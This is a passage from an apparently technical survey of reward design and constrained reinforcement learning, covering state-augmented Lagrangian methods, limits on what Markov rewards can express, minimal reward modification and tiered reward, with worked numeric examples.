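An agent that can randomise between policies can achieve any weighted average of their results. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) cite a proof that, for constrained problems like theirs, the right weights then give the same optimal value as the constraints do. However, they show that knowing those weights may not help an agent find the right policy.

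One example is a robot that has to monitor two regions. It must spend at least a third of its time in each, and as much of the rest as possible in a base between them. From the base it has to move to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. The best policy is to choose at random between the two available moves, which divides the time equally between all three places.

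The robot now earns 1 point per step at the base, λ₁ in the first region and λ₂ in the second. If both weights are below 1, it spends half its time at the base, which leaves too little time for the two regions. If either weight is above 1, it stays forever in the region with the higher weight. If both are exactly 1, every policy earns the same, so the reward gives the robot no guidance.

This difficulty arises whenever the best policy has to be random. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that if several policies are optimal, any policy that mixes their actions is optimal too. So no reward can make it uniquely optimal to play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability.

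Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve the monitoring problem by adding the weights to the robot's state. During training, the robot learns what to do under many weights. In use, it keeps adjusting them, raising a region's weight when it has visited that region too little and lowering it when it has visited more than required. Each weight therefore records how far behind the robot is, and the robot changes its behaviour when the weight passes 1.

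This method provably meets every requirement in the long run with probability one and, when the adjustments are small, earns close to the best possible task reward. In a test with four regions that required 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the robot's time, all 100 runs met the requirements. An ordinary Lagrange multiplier method also satisfied the constraints on average in the smaller example, but it had to relearn its policy each time. After a weight passed 1, the Lagrange method's behaviour took about 8,000 more rounds to change.

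The guarantee is less useful for strict norms. It requires a policy that satisfies every constraint with room to spare, and no policy can commit fewer than zero violations, so the proof does not cover a complete prohibition. It also applies to averages over time. With the three policies above and a limit of 1%, the agent would alternate between reckless and idle runs and never use the careful policy.

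An infinite penalty avoids the problem of scale because no task reward can outweigh it. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes an earlier method by Sootla and colleagues that records the remaining budget in the state and sets the reward to minus infinity once the agent exceeds it. But if every useful policy has some chance of exceeding the budget, each is worth minus infinity, and the agent does nothing. The 2026 paper uses a bounded penalty instead, which makes it possible to prove limits on both lost reward and violations.

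### What a reward function can express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) ask more generally whether, given a designer's list of acceptable policies, any reward makes those policies better than all others. They allow any reward that depends on the current state, the action and the next state, so their result covers far more than penalties.

Sometimes no reward function makes every acceptable policy better than every unacceptable one. Suppose a robot must leave a building and re-enter it through two gates, and a norm requires it to re-enter by the gate it didn't leave by. Let x₁ and x₂ be the rewards for leaving by each gate, and y₁ and y₂ those for re-entering. The two acceptable policies have returns x₁ + γy₂ and x₂ + γy₁, while the two unacceptable ones have returns x₁ + γy₁ and x₂ + γy₂. Both pairs have the same total at every discount factor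 γ, so the acceptable policies cannot both be better than the unacceptable ones. Abel and colleagues prove that, for a task of this form, changing the transition probabilities would not help either.

The result is less damaging than it may seem. The designer could still make the robot obey the norm by rewarding it for leaving by the first gate and returning by the second. But no reward can allow both lawful options and exclude both unlawful ones. Some of the other inexpressible tasks have no practical importance. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out that one of the counterexamples compares two policies that differ only in a state neither ever reaches.

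If the state includes a memory of which gate the robot used to leave, a penalty for returning by the same gate is enough. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) confirms that linear temporal logic and reward machines, which use an automaton to give rewards, can both express the preference in the gate example. But a logical formula alone is either true or false, so when nothing is random it can only sort fixed policies into two groups, not rank three of them. Another option is to use a reward with several components that are kept separate. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) proves that such a reward can characterise every set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases.

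Abel and colleagues also consider several environments at once. They prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each environment but no single reward that works in all of them. For example, a robot might have to always take the left door, with a reward that depends only on the room it enters. If the left door leads to the kitchen and the right door to the office in one building, and the rooms are swapped in another, the kitchen must be worth more than the office in the first building and less in the second. Rewarding the action itself would solve this case, but the theorem shows that in others no reward works. The designer therefore has to know which environment the agent will be in.

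For a known environment, an efficient algorithm can either find a suitable reward or report that none exists. It uses a linear program that requires each acceptable policy to be better than every unacceptable one that differs from it in a single state. The algorithm depends on the designer being able to use any number as a reward. If rewards are limited to a few fixed values, such as 0 and 1, a version of the problem becomes NP-hard.

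They tested how common the problem is by drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the proportion without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Norms are not random sets of policies, so these proportions do not measure how often a real norm would have no suitable reward.

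### The cheapest change to a reward

A designer may also want to change the original reward as little as possible, for example because the changes are payments to someone else. *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (Banihashem, Singla and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem. The designer specifies which actions are permitted in each state, and every policy that is close to optimal under the new reward must take only permitted actions in the states it visits. The size of the change is measured as the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the old and new rewards.

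They prove that finding the optimal change is NP-hard. It is also hard to guarantee an approximation within a factor that grows almost as fast as the square root of the number of state-action pairs. The problem is hard because there can be so many permitted policies. With two permitted actions in each of 50 states, there are about 10¹⁵, and any one of them could be the optimal one to enforce. This is consistent with the result of Abel and colleagues, because their algorithm is efficient relative to the length of the list of acceptable policies, and here that list may be far too long.

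The problem has a solution whenever a permitted policy exists, but minimizing the cost is hard. Banihashem and colleagues give an efficient method for enforcing one chosen policy at close to the lowest cost for that policy. A designer who can change rewards freely can therefore ignore the hardness result.

The problem is also easy when actions do not affect which state comes next. Suppose a permitted action earns 5, a prohibited one earns 9, and the permitted action must end up ahead by 1. A penalty alone would lower the 9 to 4, a change of 5. The smallest sufficient change, measured by Euclidean distance, is 3.54, which lowers the 9 to 6.5 and raises the 5 to 7.5. A designer who uses only penalties may therefore change the reward more than necessary.

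Looking for a small change to the rewards can lead to a worse policy. In one simulation, an agent earned points by walking on grass that the designer wanted to preserve. The method of Banihashem and colleagues steered it to a different goal with a lower return, because that required a smaller change to the rewards than steering it around the grass. In another simulation, a simpler method kept an agent away from a cliff edge by making it move back and forth between its starting square and the next one.

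### Guarantees for known rewards and delays

A penalty can work across a whole class of environments if the designer knows enough about the class. For example, the bound of Thomas and colleagues rises with the range of the rewards and the delay before a violation, so a designer who knows only upper limits for these can use those limits. The bound does not apply to the counterexamples above because they break its assumptions. Some have rewards outside the assumed range, some have violations after the time limit, and some have violations that are merely unlikely, whereas the bound assumes that an action always has the same result.

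*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction* (2022) derives a similar bound for a penalty that starts before the violation. A program estimates the probability that the current action will lead to an unsafe state, and subtracts a multiple of that probability from the reward at each step. The multiple must be large enough that the best run ending in an unsafe state has a lower return than the worst safe run of the same length. Applying the penalty earlier reduces the effect of delay, but makes the deterrent depend on the accuracy of the program's estimates.

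### Tiered Reward

Zhou, Raman and colleagues (2022), in *Tiered Reward*, offer a guarantee that also covers random environments. The designer does not need to know the transition probabilities, but has to sort all states into goals, obstacles and background states. States of the same kind have the same reward, and a run ends when the agent reaches a goal or an obstacle. The rewards must satisfy

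r_obstacle < r_background / (1 − γ) < r_goal.

The middle term, w, is the return from wandering among background states forever. A run that reaches a goal at step t returns w + γᵗ(r_goal − w), which is higher the sooner the run gets there. A run that hits an obstacle at step t returns w − γᵗ(w − r_obstacle), which is below w but higher the later the collision happens.

If nothing is random, this guarantees that an agent avoids obstacles if it can do so forever. It earns at least w by avoiding them and less than w if it ever hits one. Hitting an obstacle later doesn't change this, because every background state has the same reward and the agent gains nothing extra on the way.

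In a random environment, Zhou and colleagues guarantee only that the optimal policy is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy dominates it. One policy dominates another if, at every point in time, it is at least as likely to have reached a goal and no more likely to have hit an obstacle, and at least one of these probabilities differs between the two policies. Under the tiered rewards, the dominating policy has a higher return, so a dominated policy can never be optimal.

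This is weaker than avoidance because a policy can be undominated but dangerous. At γ = 0.9, rewards of −11 for an obstacle, −1 for a background state and 0 for a goal satisfy the condition, with w = −10. Suppose the agent can either wander for ever or take a step that leads to the goal 10% of the time and to an obstacle 90% of the time. The step is worth 0.9 × (−11) = −9.9 and wandering is worth −10, so the agent takes the step. Neither policy dominates the other, because wandering never reaches the goal. If the reward for an obstacle were −1,010, the agent would take the step only when the risk of hitting an obstacle was below about 1%. The designer therefore still has to decide how much risk to accept for a chance of reaching the goal.

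Even so, the condition rules out many bad rewards. Zhou and colleagues drew 1,000 random rewards for Russell and Norvig's grid that ranked the goal highest, then ordinary squares, then lava. Of these, 90.5% led to dominated policies. One reward they discuss gives −1 for lava, −0.9 for an ordinary square and 0 for the goal. At γ = 0.9, wandering forever is worth −9, so the agent does better to enter the lava, as with the large step costs described earlier.

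The condition also assumes that the agent cannot pass through an obstacle. In the two-route example at γ = 0.9, rewards of −1 for f, 0 for ordinary states and 10 for the goal satisfy the condition. But f does not end the run, so the forbidden route returns 8 and the clean one only 7.29. A stricter version, for any number of tiers, lets the agent pass through every tier except the goal. It requires all rewards to be zero or negative, and each tier's reward to be less than the next better tier's reward divided by 1 − γ. With −11 for f, −1 for ordinary states and 0 for the goal, the forbidden route returns −11 and the clean one −2.71.

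Extra tiers let the designer mark intermediate progress, and in most of the experiments the agent learned faster with more tiers. But the rewards grow exponentially in magnitude from the best tier to the worst. When Zhou and colleagues scaled them to lie between −1 and 0 for a deep-learning program, the rewards for every tier above the third were within about a millionth of 0. In a maze of four rooms, agents learned more slowly as the number of tiers rose above five, probably because the program could no longer distinguish the better tiers.
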